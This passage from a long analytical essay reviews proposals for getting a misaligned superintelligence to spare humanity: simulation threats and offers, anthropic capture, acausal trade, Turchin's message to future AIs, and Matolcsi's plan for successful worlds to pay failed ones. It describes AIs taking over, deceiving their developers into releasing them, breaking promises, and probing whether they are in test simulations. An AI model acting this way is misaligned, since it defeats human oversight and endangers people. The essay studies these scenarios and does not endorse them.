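This argument gets weaker as the AI expands, because it becomes less plausible that anyone would pay for such a large simulation. A merely temporary decision to spare people could then lapse. Nelson's demand that the AI rewrite its own code deals with this, provided the rewriting happens early. The AI might also destroy the world before it ever considers whether it is simulated, which is the first failure on Nelson's list. He thought that even this could be a partial success if the AI later changed its mind and recreated a world for people to live in. (Nate Soares argued in 2022 that a superintelligence could tell it was in reality, and that simulators might want anything at all.)

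### How the AI counts its copies

The AI also has to base its credence that it is simulated on the proportion of its copies that are simulated, as the indifference principle recommends. Nelson worried that its makers, sure that their own world was real, might instead program that belief into it as an axiom. If the AI came about through an evolutionary process, the same axiom might evolve because it was useful. Nelson considered the axiom irrational, since AIs in that position would on average achieve more of their goals if they accepted that they might be in a simulation. However, that average includes the simulated AIs, and an AI with the axiom is certain that it isn't one of them.

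Even an AI that accepts the indifference principle may not accept Nelson's use of it. Dr Evil and his duplicate exist in the same world, so he can count two people and give each possibility 50%. Nelson's copies exist only in the future in which humanity succeeds, and the real rogue AI exists only in the other one. Suppose that humanity has a 5% chance of success, and that if it succeeds it runs 100 copies. An AI could weigh each future by the number of copies in it:

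q = (0.05 × 100) / (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 84%.

Or the AI could first consider which future it is in, and assign a 5% chance to the one with simulators, however many copies they run. At 10 planets to one, an 84% chance is more than enough to restrain the AI and 5% is too little. The indifference principle applies when one knows the fraction of observers who live in simulations, but here the AI is unsure of that fraction. If both futures are real branches of a many-worlds universe, the principle applies more directly, though the AI still has to weight each branch by its measure.

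A rogue AI could have any of an enormous number of goals, too many for anyone to simulate, but this has little effect on the odds that a given AI is in a simulation. Suppose there are a million equally likely kinds of rogue AI and the simulators pick at random which ones to run. Each kind is then a million times less likely to appear in a simulation than if it were the only kind, but it is also a million times less likely to be the one that really took over, so the ratio between the two chances is unchanged.

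Nelson suggested that an AI using EDT might also try to shift the odds by creating many simulated copies of itself. Doing so would be evidence that other AIs like it had done the same, and so that most AIs in its position were in simulations run by a rogue AI, which would have no reason to reward kindness to humans. Turchin expects friendly AIs to create more copies than rogue ones. A rogue AI gives up perhaps a millionth of its resources by treating people well, whereas human lives are a friendly AI's main concern, so a friendly AI has much more reason to devote resources to copies.

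The AI could also avoid this pressure by rewriting itself, before it learned anything about the outside world, so that no promise of this kind could influence it. But its simulated copies would do the same, and the simulators would shut them down. The AI therefore gains from the change only if it expects simulators to give up on AIs that have made it. To discourage the change, simulators would have to carry out the punishment even when they could see in advance that it would fail. Vassar doubted that people could commit themselves to running the simulations at all once they had their friendly AI and no longer needed anything from the rogue one.

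### Anthropic capture

Nelson's rogue AI is unusually easy to reward inside a simulation because it wants to complete a finite calculation, and a calculation completed in a simulation has really been done. An AI that wants paperclips may be harder to reward this way, since a simulated paperclip may not count as a paperclip.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "anthropic capture" for the possibility that the thought that it may be in a simulation influences an AI's behaviour. In his scenario, the simulators are other, more mature civilisations that run their simulations at some unspecified time and reward an AI for cooperating with its creators. To earn the reward, the AI must not escape from confinement or act against its creators' interests. This requires more than sparing the Earth, because the AI would have to give up taking over the world even if it could.

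A paperclip maximiser would probably not agree to this. Bostrom pointed out that an AI with linear values can affect far more paperclips if its world is real than if it is simulated. It may therefore act almost as if it were certain that its world was real, even if it thinks this fairly unlikely. If cooperating meant losing a million planets in reality and gaining the equivalent of one planet in a simulation, the AI would cooperate only if q, the chance that it is simulated, were above 99.9999%.

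The case is different for an AI that needs few resources to be satisfied. Bostrom's examples were an AI that wants exactly forty-five virtual paperclips and an AI that wants "reward tokens", secret strings of numbers that its makers generated in advance and hand out while it behaves. In a separate discussion of incentives, he supposed that the first token gives the AI 99% of the utility it could ever have, and the second gives it 99% of what remains. Such an AI always cooperates if it thinks that rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and that cooperating keeps the risk below 1%. A modest credence that it is in a simulation whose owners punish rebellion could be enough for it to see a 2% risk in rebelling. This could work even if the AI was not in a simulation and did not think it probable that it was.

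With two changes, the simulators could again influence the paperclip maximiser. They can ask for less, so that c is one planet instead of the whole reachable universe. They can also reward the AI outside the simulation, with planets in their own universe where it can make real paperclips. The AI must then care about what happens outside the simulation and believe that the simulators will deliver the reward. Nelson noted that an AI's goals might rule this out. For example, an AI might explicitly aim never to let anyone manipulate it by rewards or punishments, even when giving in would serve its other goals.

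### An AI that wants only to survive

An AI that cares only about its own survival has little use for another planet but a great deal to lose if simulators switch it off. Matolcsi thinks people could ask such an AI for much more than the Earth. He proposes asking it to build a successor that shares human goals and has a built-in duty to protect the original AI, and then to hand power to that successor. He would guarantee the survival of a simulated AI that did this. One that merely left people alone would get a 50% chance of survival, and one that harmed them unnecessarily would get at most 25%.

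Suppose that in reality, leaving people alone would raise the AI's risk of destruction by 0.1 percentage points, perhaps because they might one day build a rival. In the simulation it raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%. Restraint then pays when

q × 0.25 > (1 − q) × 0.001,

which requires a q of only about 0.4%. If handing over power would add 5 percentage points to the risk in reality, the AI would prefer that to merely leaving people alone once q exceeded about 9%. Those two risks are invented, and everything depends on them. An AI that saw human-controlled successors as a serious danger would demand much better odds before creating one.

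An AI that wants only a high reward signal is in a similar position, but simulators would need even fewer resources to reward it. The signal can be just as high inside a simulation as outside, so they would only have to keep a server running, not give up any planets. The AI might want the Earth's matter to protect its signal in reality, but one more planet would hardly make it safer if it already controlled many others. The survival argument would be weaker, though, if the AI were content for *some* copy of it to survive somewhere, because it could then accept the end of a simulated copy as long as another copy kept running in reality.

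### Turchin's messages

Nelson's promise depends on the rogue AI believing that he, or somebody who shares his intentions, will one day have a friendly AI. Turchin considers this its weak point. In a text addressed to future AIs and first circulated around 2018, he tried to remove the dependence on any one person. He argued that a friendly AI anywhere in the universe could run the simulations, even one built by aliens. AI developers will also test their systems in simulations for ordinary safety reasons, and a self-improving AI will probably test its successors the same way. He added that rogue AIs imitating friendly ones might run the simulations too.

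These simulators would be testing whether an AI treated humans well after it had begun to improve itself but before it became superintelligent. The AI is asked to preserve human lives and, ideally, to use a small part of its resources to imitate a benevolent AI. If it refuses, the simulators may switch it off or inflict "infinite negative utility", a punishment that is infinitely bad by the AI's own standards. Nelson's proposal included no such threat of punishment.

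Turchin also suggested that the simulation might contain further simulations, with the number of levels chosen at random, so that an AI that broke out of one could never rule out being watched from the next. He listed coincidences that might hint at a simulation, such as the Sun and the Moon appearing the same size in the sky. He wanted this evidence to stay weak, because an AI that was sure of being watched would only pretend to be benevolent.

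His estimate of q multiplies three probabilities, which he describes as minimal:

- 0.5 that the AI is in a simulation.
- 0.1 that the simulation is testing its behaviour.
- 0.1 that the test is mainly about whether it is violent towards its creators.

The product is 0.005, or 0.5%. Turchin reasons that the AI should be willing to use 0.5% of its resources to avoid being switched off. Treating humans well would take less than a millionth of them, so he puts the expected benefit at at least 5,000 times what the AI gives up. He treats being switched off in a simulation as a loss equal to everything the AI could own in reality. That may be right for an AI that cares about its own survival. A paperclip maximiser would instead care how many real paperclips the simulators offer in return, and at a q of 0.5% they would have to offer more than 199 planets for the one it spares.

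Turchin acknowledges that many of his arguments resemble Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. An AI might ignore small probabilities, or it might find equally small reasons to kill everyone. Turchin replies that some of the probabilities are not small, because the chance of being in a simulation is likely above 50%. However, his minimal estimate for a simulation that tests how the AI treats its creators is 0.5%. He adds that the reasons for killing people and for sparing them don't cancel out, because an AI that spares people can still kill them later, but it can't undo an extinction. This reply works better for large but finite stakes than for infinite ones. Vassar had already pointed out that a small chance of an infinite payoff might exist only if the world is real, and by the same reasoning the AI should then act as though the world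 is real.

Donald Hobson raised Bostrom's point about paperclip maximisers with Turchin in a comment on an early draft. An AI that values only what happens in reality will act as if its world is real, because nothing it does in a simulation matters to it. Turchin answered that real observers, such as an alien AI, might be watching, and might trust the AI less in future dealings if it destroyed its creators. He also proposed that the simulation could be a test before release. An AI that failed would never exist in the real world, so one that wanted real paperclips would have a strong reason to pass. But developers would presumably refuse to release an AI that had taken over its test world, even if it had spared everybody in it. An AI that has taken over has therefore either already failed such a test or was never in one, so the prospect of release gives it no reason to spare anyone.

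## Soares's case that decision theory gives no reason for generosity, 2022

By 2022 some people interested in decision theory held a loose version of these ideas. They supposed that an AI using logical decision theory (LDT) would be cooperative and might therefore leave humanity a few stars. Nate Soares, who wrote the paper on functional decision theory with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought they had misunderstood the theory. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, he argued that neither acausal trade nor the chance of being simulated would lead a paperclip maximiser to spare people. Matolcsi wrote *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* two years later, partly in response.

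### When an LDT agent cooperates

Soares starts with a version of Newcomb's problem that has no predictor. Somebody puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another, and the agent may take either box or both. An LDT agent takes both. It leaves the $1,000 behind in the original problem only because the predictor would have left out the $1 million if it had foreseen the agent taking both boxes.

Likewise, in the prisoner's dilemma, an LDT agent cooperates with its twin because the twin's choice depends on its own. If its opponent is a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, the agent defects, because nothing it does or might have done would change the word.

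Soares allows that an LDT agent would cooperate even with a rock if doing so won it enough cooperation from others. Suppose a tenth of the opponents it may face are rocks, and the rest are agents who cooperate only with those who would cooperate both with them and with a rock. With the payoffs from the twins' dilemma, a policy of defecting against rocks earns an extra $1,000 in one encounter in ten and loses at least $999,000 in each of the other nine. The agent's treatment of a helpless party therefore depends on who else it expects to deal with and how much they have to offer. Soares doubts that agents who punish the exploitation of rocks hold much of the universe's wealth, but this is a guess about the universe and doesn't follow from the decision theory.

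### Why people resemble the rock

Suppose people have a paperclip maximiser locked in a box and offer to release it in exchange for half the universe. Soares expects it to trick or manipulate them into letting it out. Even if it couldn't, he thinks the bargain would fail, because the people can't make their decision depend on whether the AI will keep its promise.

A developer might look over an AI's code, find it hard to follow, and guess that there is a 50% chance it will give her half the universe. That is a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than whatever the next company's AI would leave, so she releases it. But she would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to her. When the AI looks back on her decision from the distant future, it sees that giving her half the universe would halve the number of paperclips it could make, and that she would have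 released it whether or not it was going to share.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the point again in 2025, in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* compares the developer to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to her, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. She should buy if the chance that the car works is above 80%. But if the salesman can tell that she knows nothing about cars, he will bring out a broken one. He might be honest with a mechanic. FairBot, the program that cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will, is like the mechanic. It can read the other program's code, which gives that program a reason to cooperate.

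An AI could exploit the difference between the mechanic and the novice. Soares imagines one that hides a password in the parts of its mind that people struggle to understand. It keeps its bargains with anyone perceptive enough to find the password and cheats everyone else. It could then trade with other superintelligences and still betray its makers.

Soares thinks that anyone who could read an AI's mind well enough to make the bargain would have no use for it. They would have to confirm that a mind much more intelligent than theirs would keep its promise, that no hidden part of it would later overwrite the promise, and that it had promised what they really wanted. An AI trained on human language might know what people meant and could promise to work out the details later, but people would still have to check that the promise in its mind referred to the right thing. Soares argues that people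 with those skills could build an AI that benefited them unconditionally. Or they could keep the paperclip maximiser on a disk until it wrote them a successor that used 0.1% of the universe for paperclips and the rest for human purposes.

Soares's argument works well against a bargain between an AI and the people who release it. It does not carry over to the traders in the earlier proposals, who need not share people's inability to predict the AI. Nelson's simulators run a copy of the AI and watch what it does, so they don't have to predict its behavior from its code. Oesterheld's distant cooperators need only reason similarly to the AI, and some of them may be superintelligences that can work out what it would do.

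### Half a universe for one percent

People could instead try to make the AI unsure where it is. In Soares's version, they promise that if the AI gives them half the universe, they will use their half to run many copies of it as it was when it made the choice, and will reward the copies that are generous. The AI then can't tell whether it is the original or one of the copies. How much would the reward be? They can't pay out a whole half of the universe, so he puts it at 1%. The AI's options are:

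- Take everything. People never get to run the copies, and the total is 1 universe of paperclips.
- Give people half. The AI keeps 0.5 and receives 0.01, so the total is 0.51.

The AI takes everything, whatever the exact figures. If it gives away a share s and people return r, it ends up with 1 − s + r. People can't return more than they received, so r is at most s and the AI never ends up with more than 1.

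Running more copies doesn't help either. Suppose that people run N copies and share the reward among them, so that each copy earns 0.01/N by its own generosity. An AI that considers itself equally likely to be any of the N copies or the original has an N/(N + 1) chance of being simulated. Even if it considers only the effects of its own choice, it expects to gain

N/(N + 1) × 0.01/N = 0.01/(N + 1)

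from being generous. It also has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being the original and giving up half a universe, so it expects to lose 0.5/(N + 1). The loss is fifty times the gain, whether there are ten copies or ten trillion.

Both calculations assume that what the AI gets in return comes out of what it gave up. In Nelson's proposal it comes from a different future, in which people built a friendly AI first and have resources of their own. Those people can give ten planets in exchange for one without having received any planets from the rogue AI. Soares's calculation doesn't show that such a trade would fail.

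### Recognising reality

Soares also considers a developer who raises a young AI in a series of increasingly realistic simulations, so that it is never sure it has reached the real world. He thinks the AI would recognize the real world, because it contains far more computing power than any simulation the developer could run. It is also the first world where the AI could find a convincing account of how it came to exist, and the first whose resources are continuous with the computers it runs on.

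Some features of the real world would be hard to fake. If the AI made a series of brilliant stock trades, prices would move because many people reacted, and a simulator might have to run human brains to get the reaction right. The AI could also try problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring certain very large numbers. If it gets the right factors, a great deal of computing power must have gone into finding them. Soares warns against any plan that requires a superintelligence not to learn something true.

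A developer today probably couldn't build a simulation that passes these tests, because it has only a tiny part of the real world's computing power. A later civilisation with its own superintelligence could simulate the human traders in full and find the factors. Since it would be copying the history in which the AI arose, the AI's origins would make as much sense inside the simulation as outside it. Getting the right factors proves that somebody has the computing power to find them, but not that this computing power exists in the AI's own world.

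The AI could still use more and more computing power, as gwern suggested, until its tests required more than even these simulators could provide. People would be safe only until then, unless the AI had already committed itself to restraint.

### Rival simulators

Soares objects that nobody has given a reason why simulators would reward an AI for being kind to humans. They might just as well reward it for pursuing its own goals efficiently, or for making corkscrews or giant gold obelisks. He regards the idea of a simulator that rewards kindness as wishful thinking. He doesn't claim that an AI could rule out every outer simulation, and he grants that copies of him probably exist in some simulations, though he expects them to matter little compared with the copies in ordinary physics.

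Descendants of humans would have such a reason. This would be the period in which their ancestors nearly died out, and the people in a simulated failure would be much like those ancestors. The descendants would care how an AI treats humans, and they might want to know which AIs could have taken over. A civilisation chosen at random has no comparable interest in Earth.

Rival simulators also don't all compete for the same planet. An AI that expects a reward for gold obelisks can make them out of Mars. It would use the Earth only if it had run out of other planets, or if the simulators who want obelisks offered more for the last planet than the descendants did. A simulator that rewards efficiency would count sparing the Earth as a waste, but of only one planet among a great many. To cancel the descendants' offer altogether, a simulator would have to reward killing people in particular, and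 by about as much as the descendants reward sparing them.

Soares's objection is stronger if one thinks of the trade as an auction. The simulators' goodwill is limited, and they could direct it to countless things besides humans. He doubts that "a star system for your creators" would be the winning bid. The descendants' special interest makes it more likely that somebody bids for the Earth, but it is little evidence of how many descendants there are or how much they can offer.

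### Threats

An AI that cares only about its own sensory input seems easier to influence, because a simulator can control everything it experiences. Suppose it wants to keep a reward signal at 1 for as long as possible. In the few worlds where people survive, they run enormous numbers of copies of it and set the signal to 0 for every copy that refuses to hand over half the universe. Almost all the AIs in this position are then simulated, so giving in seems to get the AI more reward.

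Soares calls this a threat, since people would be giving something up to harm the AI and make it comply. He holds that LDT agents don't give in to threats, because others gain by threatening an agent only if it is known to give in. Suppose giving in to one threat would leave the AI one planet better off than taking the punishment, but being an agent that gives in could attract other threats and lose it 1,000 planets. It should refuse if giving in raises the chance of that loss by more than one in a thousand.

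Soares replies that people stubborn enough to carry out the punishment anyway would have to see clearly that the AI was never going to give in and still spend their resources on making its copies miserable. Anyone who defends the plan because it might work admits that it depends on the AI's response. He also thinks that an AI which gave in to truly stubborn people would reward stubbornness in general. Other agents would remove their own ability to back down, hide the evidence that they had done it on purpose, and make demands of their own.

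Soares doesn't claim this holds in every possible world. An LDT agent could give in to people who punish regardless, if that wouldn't encourage anyone else. He calls it a strong guess that giving in is a bad policy given the agents that actually exist. The guess seems reasonable for an AI that expects to meet many other powerful agents, but it is less secure for one that has just taken over the only inhabited planet it knows of and may never meet anyone.

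### Commitment races

Refusing threats is itself a commitment, and other agents can make commitments too. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes the trouble this could cause. He considers agents who choose acts entirely by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation came about. Such agents will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and they will give in to any credible threat themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputations. Each therefore wants to commit itself before it learns what the others have committed to.

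The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, unless the other has already thrown out his. The payoffs might be as follows, with the agent's listed first.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 0 / 0 | −1 / 5 |
| Agent keeps going | 5 / −1 | −100 / −100 |

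Let p be the agent's probability that the other driver will swerve. If she treats his choice as independent of hers, she keeps going when 5p − 100(1 − p) > −(1 − p), that is, when p is above about 95%. If each driver reasons this way and is 96% sure that the other will swerve, both keep going and crash.

Kokotajlo gave the example of two AIs that each commit early on to punishing anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they end up in an all-out war that neither wanted. Kokotajlo wasn't certain the problem was serious, but he thought AIs might be more prone to it than people,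 since an AI can make a drastic commitment just by rewriting its code.

Yudkowsky answers that a sensible agent can accept an unfair demand some of the time, rather than always giving in or always refusing. Suppose that two agents are dividing $10, that neither gets anything if they disagree, and that an even split is fair. If one demands $6, the other should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The greedy agent then expects slightly less than the $5 it would get from an even split. The other agent still gets $4 most of the time, or about $3.33 on average, instead of nothing. It responds the same way whether or not the greedy agent committed to the demand beforehand, so committing first gives no advantage.

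This works if the other agent adjusts its demands to the response it expects. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that nothing guarantees that it will. An agent that adopts the fair policy refuses to let its policy depend on the other's demands, to avoid exploitation. The other agent may refuse for the same reason, having decided that most opponents will back down. Two agents with the same decision theory can still reach different conclusions, because they may describe the problem differently or start with different beliefs about whom they will meet.

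Updateless reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty. An updateless agent ignores facts that would weaken its bargaining position, including the other side's demand. DiGiovanni notes that two updateless agents are therefore playing Chicken again, choosing simultaneously based on their prior beliefs. He still expects that intelligent agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, because more opponents will accept fair demands than unfair ones. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) suggests that updateless agents may do worse on average in complex environments. They can keep acting on mistaken early beliefs, and they may fail to coordinate.

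Nobody seems to have a general solution to commitment races. In April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and kept only the weaker claim that the proposal could stop slightly incompatible demands from escalating into disaster.

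Some philosophers would also question whether a good policy makes each refusal rational. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, argues that taking both boxes is rational even when they are transparent and the people who take only one mostly leave richer. By the same reasoning, an AI might be irrational to refuse a threat when punishment is certain to follow, even if refusers do well in general. A causal decision theory (CDT) agent would give in at that point unless it had already committed not to. But DiGiovanni observes that a CDT agent can commit in advance to resist exploitation, so refusing threats is not unique to LDT.

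Soares's claim is plausible against people who would make a threat only because they expected it to succeed, but less plausible as a rule for all superintelligences. In either case, anyone hoping to save the Earth with threats would be relying on an AI to give in when it has strong reasons not to, and inviting a dangerous conflict if it doesn't.

### Why an offer differs

An offer avoids most of these problems. If simulators give the AI ten planets for sparing one, the AI is better off than if they had never existed. A reputation for accepting such deals attracts more of them, which benefits the AI, so it has no reason to refuse offers as a matter of policy.

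Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on what would have happened without it. Turchin's "infinite negative utility" is plainly a threat, because the AI would not otherwise have suffered it. Ending a simulation is harder to classify. It takes nothing from a paperclip maximiser or from Nelson's rogue AI, but an AI that wants each of its copies to survive might see it as killing a hostage. Simulators who want to avoid making threats could give every copy at least as much as it would have had if they had left it alone, and more if it shows restraint.

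Even if the offer is genuine, the two sides must still settle how many planets the AI gets for sparing Earth. Suppose that Earth is worth 1 planet to the AI and that the simulators would give up to 100 to save it. The deal creates a gain of 99 planets, so a fair offer is 50.5, which leaves each side with a gain of 49.5. If the simulators offer only 10, they keep a gain of 90. An AI that followed Yudkowsky's rule for splitting the $10 would accept that offer with a probability just below 49.5/90, or 55%. Under ordinary expected utility, the AI should always accept ten planets for one, but an AI that takes bargaining seriously might hold out for more. The simulators could then lose Earth by offering too little, even though they could easily have offered more.

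### Half the universe and one planet

Soares is most convincing about trades involving large shares of a universe. In the discussion under his post, he asks what successful humans would gain by turning half their universe into paperclips in return for half a universe of human flourishing elsewhere. They could get as much flourishing by using that half themselves. Making paperclips also takes the fewest resources in a universe with a paperclip maximiser, and helping people takes the fewest in one with a friendly AI, so moving production around only uses more resources.

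The trade would make sense if people got less and less from each additional galaxy, but Soares doubts that they do. He guesses that one large universe is worth more than two small ones, since more people can enjoy one another's company. Some of his readers strongly disagreed. Someone who mainly wants a good future for herself, her family and a hundred million others can have nearly all of it with a tiny part of the universe, and would willingly give up much of the rest to make that future more secure.

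Soares also considers the AI giving people just one star system, which he takes to be about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. If there were even a 10⁻²³ chance that people released the AI only because it would later give them a star system, doing so would be a good policy for it. Soares thinks the AI could become sure enough that this wasn't why they released it. That would take about as much evidence as eighty coin tosses, and a superintelligence could study records of the decision, scan the brains of those who made it, and see that their choice hadn't depended on getting a star system. This argument again concerns the people who released the AI, and studying them tells it little about whether someone else is running a copy of it.

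Soares is less definite about whether outsiders would trade with the AI to spare humanity. He allows that an AI with diminishing returns might have little use for its last star system, and that some distant civilisation might have so much matter that it would trade some to save a few species. He suggests, half-jokingly, that people might get a few kilograms of computing material. He finds it simpler to hope for aliens who buy stored brain scans from the AI, and in the discussion he adds that the branches where humanity succeeds may be too rare to offer much in trade.

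Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that these concessions give up the main point. He agrees that decision theory won't get people a large fraction of the universe. But he thinks misaligned AIs are somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on what living humans want. He also thinks Soares switched partway through from this question to whether people would get half the universe. By Soares's figure for a star system, a trillionth of the reachable universe is a trillion star systems. Even so, Greenblatt thinks an AI willing to spend that much might kill hundreds of millions of people in a conflict or in its hurry to outrun rival AIs, and might then offer most of the survivors a choice between being frozen and being killed.

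The 2025 restatement takes the opposite view of small amounts. According to *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a superintelligence won't give up resources "even in small quantities" to keep a promise to humans when it can lie instead. It also won't have human honour, which evolved because people deal with one another repeatedly. Even among humans, honour often failed when one side became much stronger, as when European colonists broke their treaties with Native Americans. A young AI might be sincere, but the superintelligence it becomes would be no more bound by its promise than an adult is by one she made at age four.

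This supports the conclusion that, for promises to the AI's makers, a small request is no better than a large one, because the AI gets nothing in return. The size of the request matters a great deal if someone outside might reward the AI. If the AI puts the chance of that reward at one in a thousand and values resources linearly, it would spare one planet for a reward of just over 999 planets, which a civilisation with galaxies at its disposal could provide. To spare half the reachable universe at the same odds, it would require a reward of almost 500 such universes.

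## The 2024 proposal that successful worlds pay for failed ones

Soares showed that people can't bargain for their lives with resources the AI gave them. In September 2024, David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposed using resources from worlds where humanity succeeds in building a superintelligence that shares its goals. He wrote that some of the winners there should use their own planets to save people in the worlds where humanity failed. He had heard parts of the idea from various people and was frustrated that nobody had written it up.

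### What the AI has to do

The plan starts after humanity has succeeded and spread across as much of the universe as it can reach.

1. The winners simulate a large number of societies that are about to build a superintelligence, and wait for a misaligned AI to take over.
2. They watch what it does. It must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, and otherwise leave people unharmed.
3. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm people. They are to live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and the AI may interfere only as much as it takes to stop them from wiping themselves out.
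4. The winners' own superintelligences check that the change will bind the AI and all its successors. If it will, the winners reveal themselves and give the AI 10 planets in the real universe, to use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture anyone.
5. If the AI harms people, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has bound itself, the winners stop it. The most it can then expect is a server to run on.

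The AI has to bind itself early, before it is intelligent enough or knows enough to work out whether its world is real. Matolcsi, like Bostrom, thinks that an advanced civilisation could convincingly simulate an AI at that stage. If computers weren't good enough, the winners could let life evolve on real planets under an artificial sky and watch it with tiny robots. After binding itself, the AI is free to conquer everything except the Earth. The commitment still holds once the AI has spread far enough to be confident that its world is real, as does the rewritten code that Nelson demanded.

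It is hard to bind a mind that is about to improve itself, because the AI would have to solve much the same alignment problem that its makers failed to solve. Matolcsi would let the AI take as long as it needed, and expects a sensible AI to do this work anyway before it builds smarter successors.

He would give the full 10 planets only if the AI left everyone alive, and would subtract from them in proportion to the number of people killed in the takeover. He would still give 2 planets if some people survived permanently in freedom, or if the AI killed everyone but scanned their brains and ran the scans in a virtual world, provided the copies had experiences like those of the originals. An AI that improved life on Earth, in ways that he later approved of and the inhabitants didn't mind, would get another 10. The deductions would do little to limit violence during the takeover. An AI that could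 make its victory more certain by killing a billion people would lose only about one planet, far less than it would gain from a better chance of winning a universe.

Soares had argued that nobody knows how to specify what people really want, so people couldn't ask an AI for it. Matolcsi answers that the AI only has to predict what people's descendants would reward, much as it learned in training to predict which answers people would rate highly. It won't guess perfectly, but he is asking it to leave people alone, which is much easier to get right than an ideal future. His main reason for publishing was to help it guess. A real AI that reads the post learns that some people in its own past meant to reward AIs for leaving people alone, which is evidence that similar people in successful worlds went through with it.

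### The terms of the trade

Matolcsi says in a footnote that the plan does not trick the AI, because people in luckier worlds are paying for the lives of people in unluckier ones. The plan still looks like a trick, and its title encourages that reading.

Let p be the measure of the worlds that humans win and 1 − p the measure of those that the AI wins, leaving out all other outcomes. The humans pay x planets in total in each world they control. The AI gives up one planet, the Earth, in each world it controls. A paperclip maximiser that adds up paperclips across all these worlds gains from restraint when

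px > (1 − p) × 1.

If p is 0.1, x must exceed 9, and if p is 0.000001, x must exceed 999,999. Turchin, who wrote the earlier message to future AIs, guessed in the comments on the post that p is about 10%, give or take a factor of ten. He concluded that the winners should offer about 10 planets for each planet with people on it. At 1%, the low end of his range, they would have to offer more than 99.

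Soares puts the condition in terms of whole universes. If humanity survives in 1/X of reality and offers 1/Y of its universe, the offer is worth something to the AI as long as 1/(X × Y) of a universe is more than it loses by preserving people. Humans who survive in one world in a thousand and pay a millionth of what they own are therefore offering a billionth of a universe. Soares had first read the plan as asking the AI for much more than a planet. When Greenblatt corrected him, he agreed that the deal would be worthwhile for the AI at that price, and moved his doubts to whether the winners could afford it. (That depends on how small p is and on how much the AI loses by any delay in its expansion.)

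Suppose that the humans have linear values too, and regard a planet saved in a failed world as worth exactly as much as a planet in a successful one. They gain only if (1 − p) × 1 > px, which is the AI's condition reversed. Like Oesterheld's queen and king with their steel, the two sides then have nothing to trade. There has to be somebody who values the Earth in the failed worlds at more than one planet. If she values it at v planets, both sides gain whenever

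(1 − p)/p < x < v(1 − p)/p.

With p at 0.1 and v at 100, any payment between 9 and 900 planets benefits both.

A commenter who writes as Ape in the coat thought the deal unfair because the simulators know where the AI is and the AI doesn't. He compared it to a bet on heads, at 99 to 1, offered by somebody who has already seen how the coin landed. One should be suspicious of such a person, because he may offer the bet only when the coin has landed tails. But the winners exist only in worlds where the AI gains by accepting. People like Matolcsi also announced the offer before anyone knew who would win.

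Matolcsi suggests three ways for the winners to influence an AI that thinks p is very small. The first is to simulate civilisations less competent than Earth's. An AI that finds itself among incompetent humans should then suspect that more capable civilisations exist elsewhere and succeed more often. The second is to simulate universes much smaller than the real one, so that the AI suspects the world outside is far richer than its own. Greenblatt accepts the first idea, provided that it amounts to a promise to help less competent civilisations, made before anyone knows how competent their own is. He doubts the second, because worlds with more measure require larger payments. The third is to tamper with the simulated AI's thinking so that it underestimates humanity's chances. A real AI that reached a low estimate then couldn't trust it, though Matolcsi isn't sure that such tampering would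 be ethical.

### Whether the number of simulations matters

In the original plan, the winners run enough simulations for the AI to think it is probably in one. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called this mostly a distraction, and Soares agreed that the number of simulations makes no difference. The inequality includes the total payment, x, but not the number of copies that share it.

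Suppose p, the share of worlds where humans win, is one in a million. The winners can run one simulation and give the AI 10 million planets, or run a million simulations and give it 10 planets for each. An updateless AI chooses one policy for all its copies, real and simulated. If that policy is to spare Earth, the AI gets 10 million planets in each world where humans win, under either plan. Averaged across all worlds, it gets 10 planets and gives up about 1.

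An AI that estimates whether it is simulated by counting its copies, weighted by measure, would put the chance at one in a million under the first plan, which runs one simulation, and about 50% under the second, which runs a million. If it simply maximises the number of planets it expects to get, it would spare the Earth under both plans, because doing so yields an expected 10 planets rather than 1 under the first and 5 rather than half a planet under the second. But an AI that dismisses one-in-a-million chances, as people often do, or that has little use for more than ten planets, would spare the Earth only under the second plan.

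Matolcsi still prefers many small payments. He isn't convinced that the first AI to take over will be an ideal maximiser, and he expects the simulations to take few resources compared with the payments. He also suspects that the winners would have to run something like a simulation anyway to find out which AIs spare people.

Splitting the payment across many simulations could backfire if the AI judges how likely each future is without counting the copies of itself in that future. Such an AI would think it was almost certainly real, however many simulations the winners ran. If it also counted only its own reward, 10 planets would be far too few, and it would require a single payment of about a million planets. Nobody can say in advance which method an AI will use. Greenblatt would set the total payment first, at perhaps one ten-millionth of the winners' resources, and expects the winners to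 find a more efficient scheme than the exact one Matolcsi proposes.

### Counter-simulations

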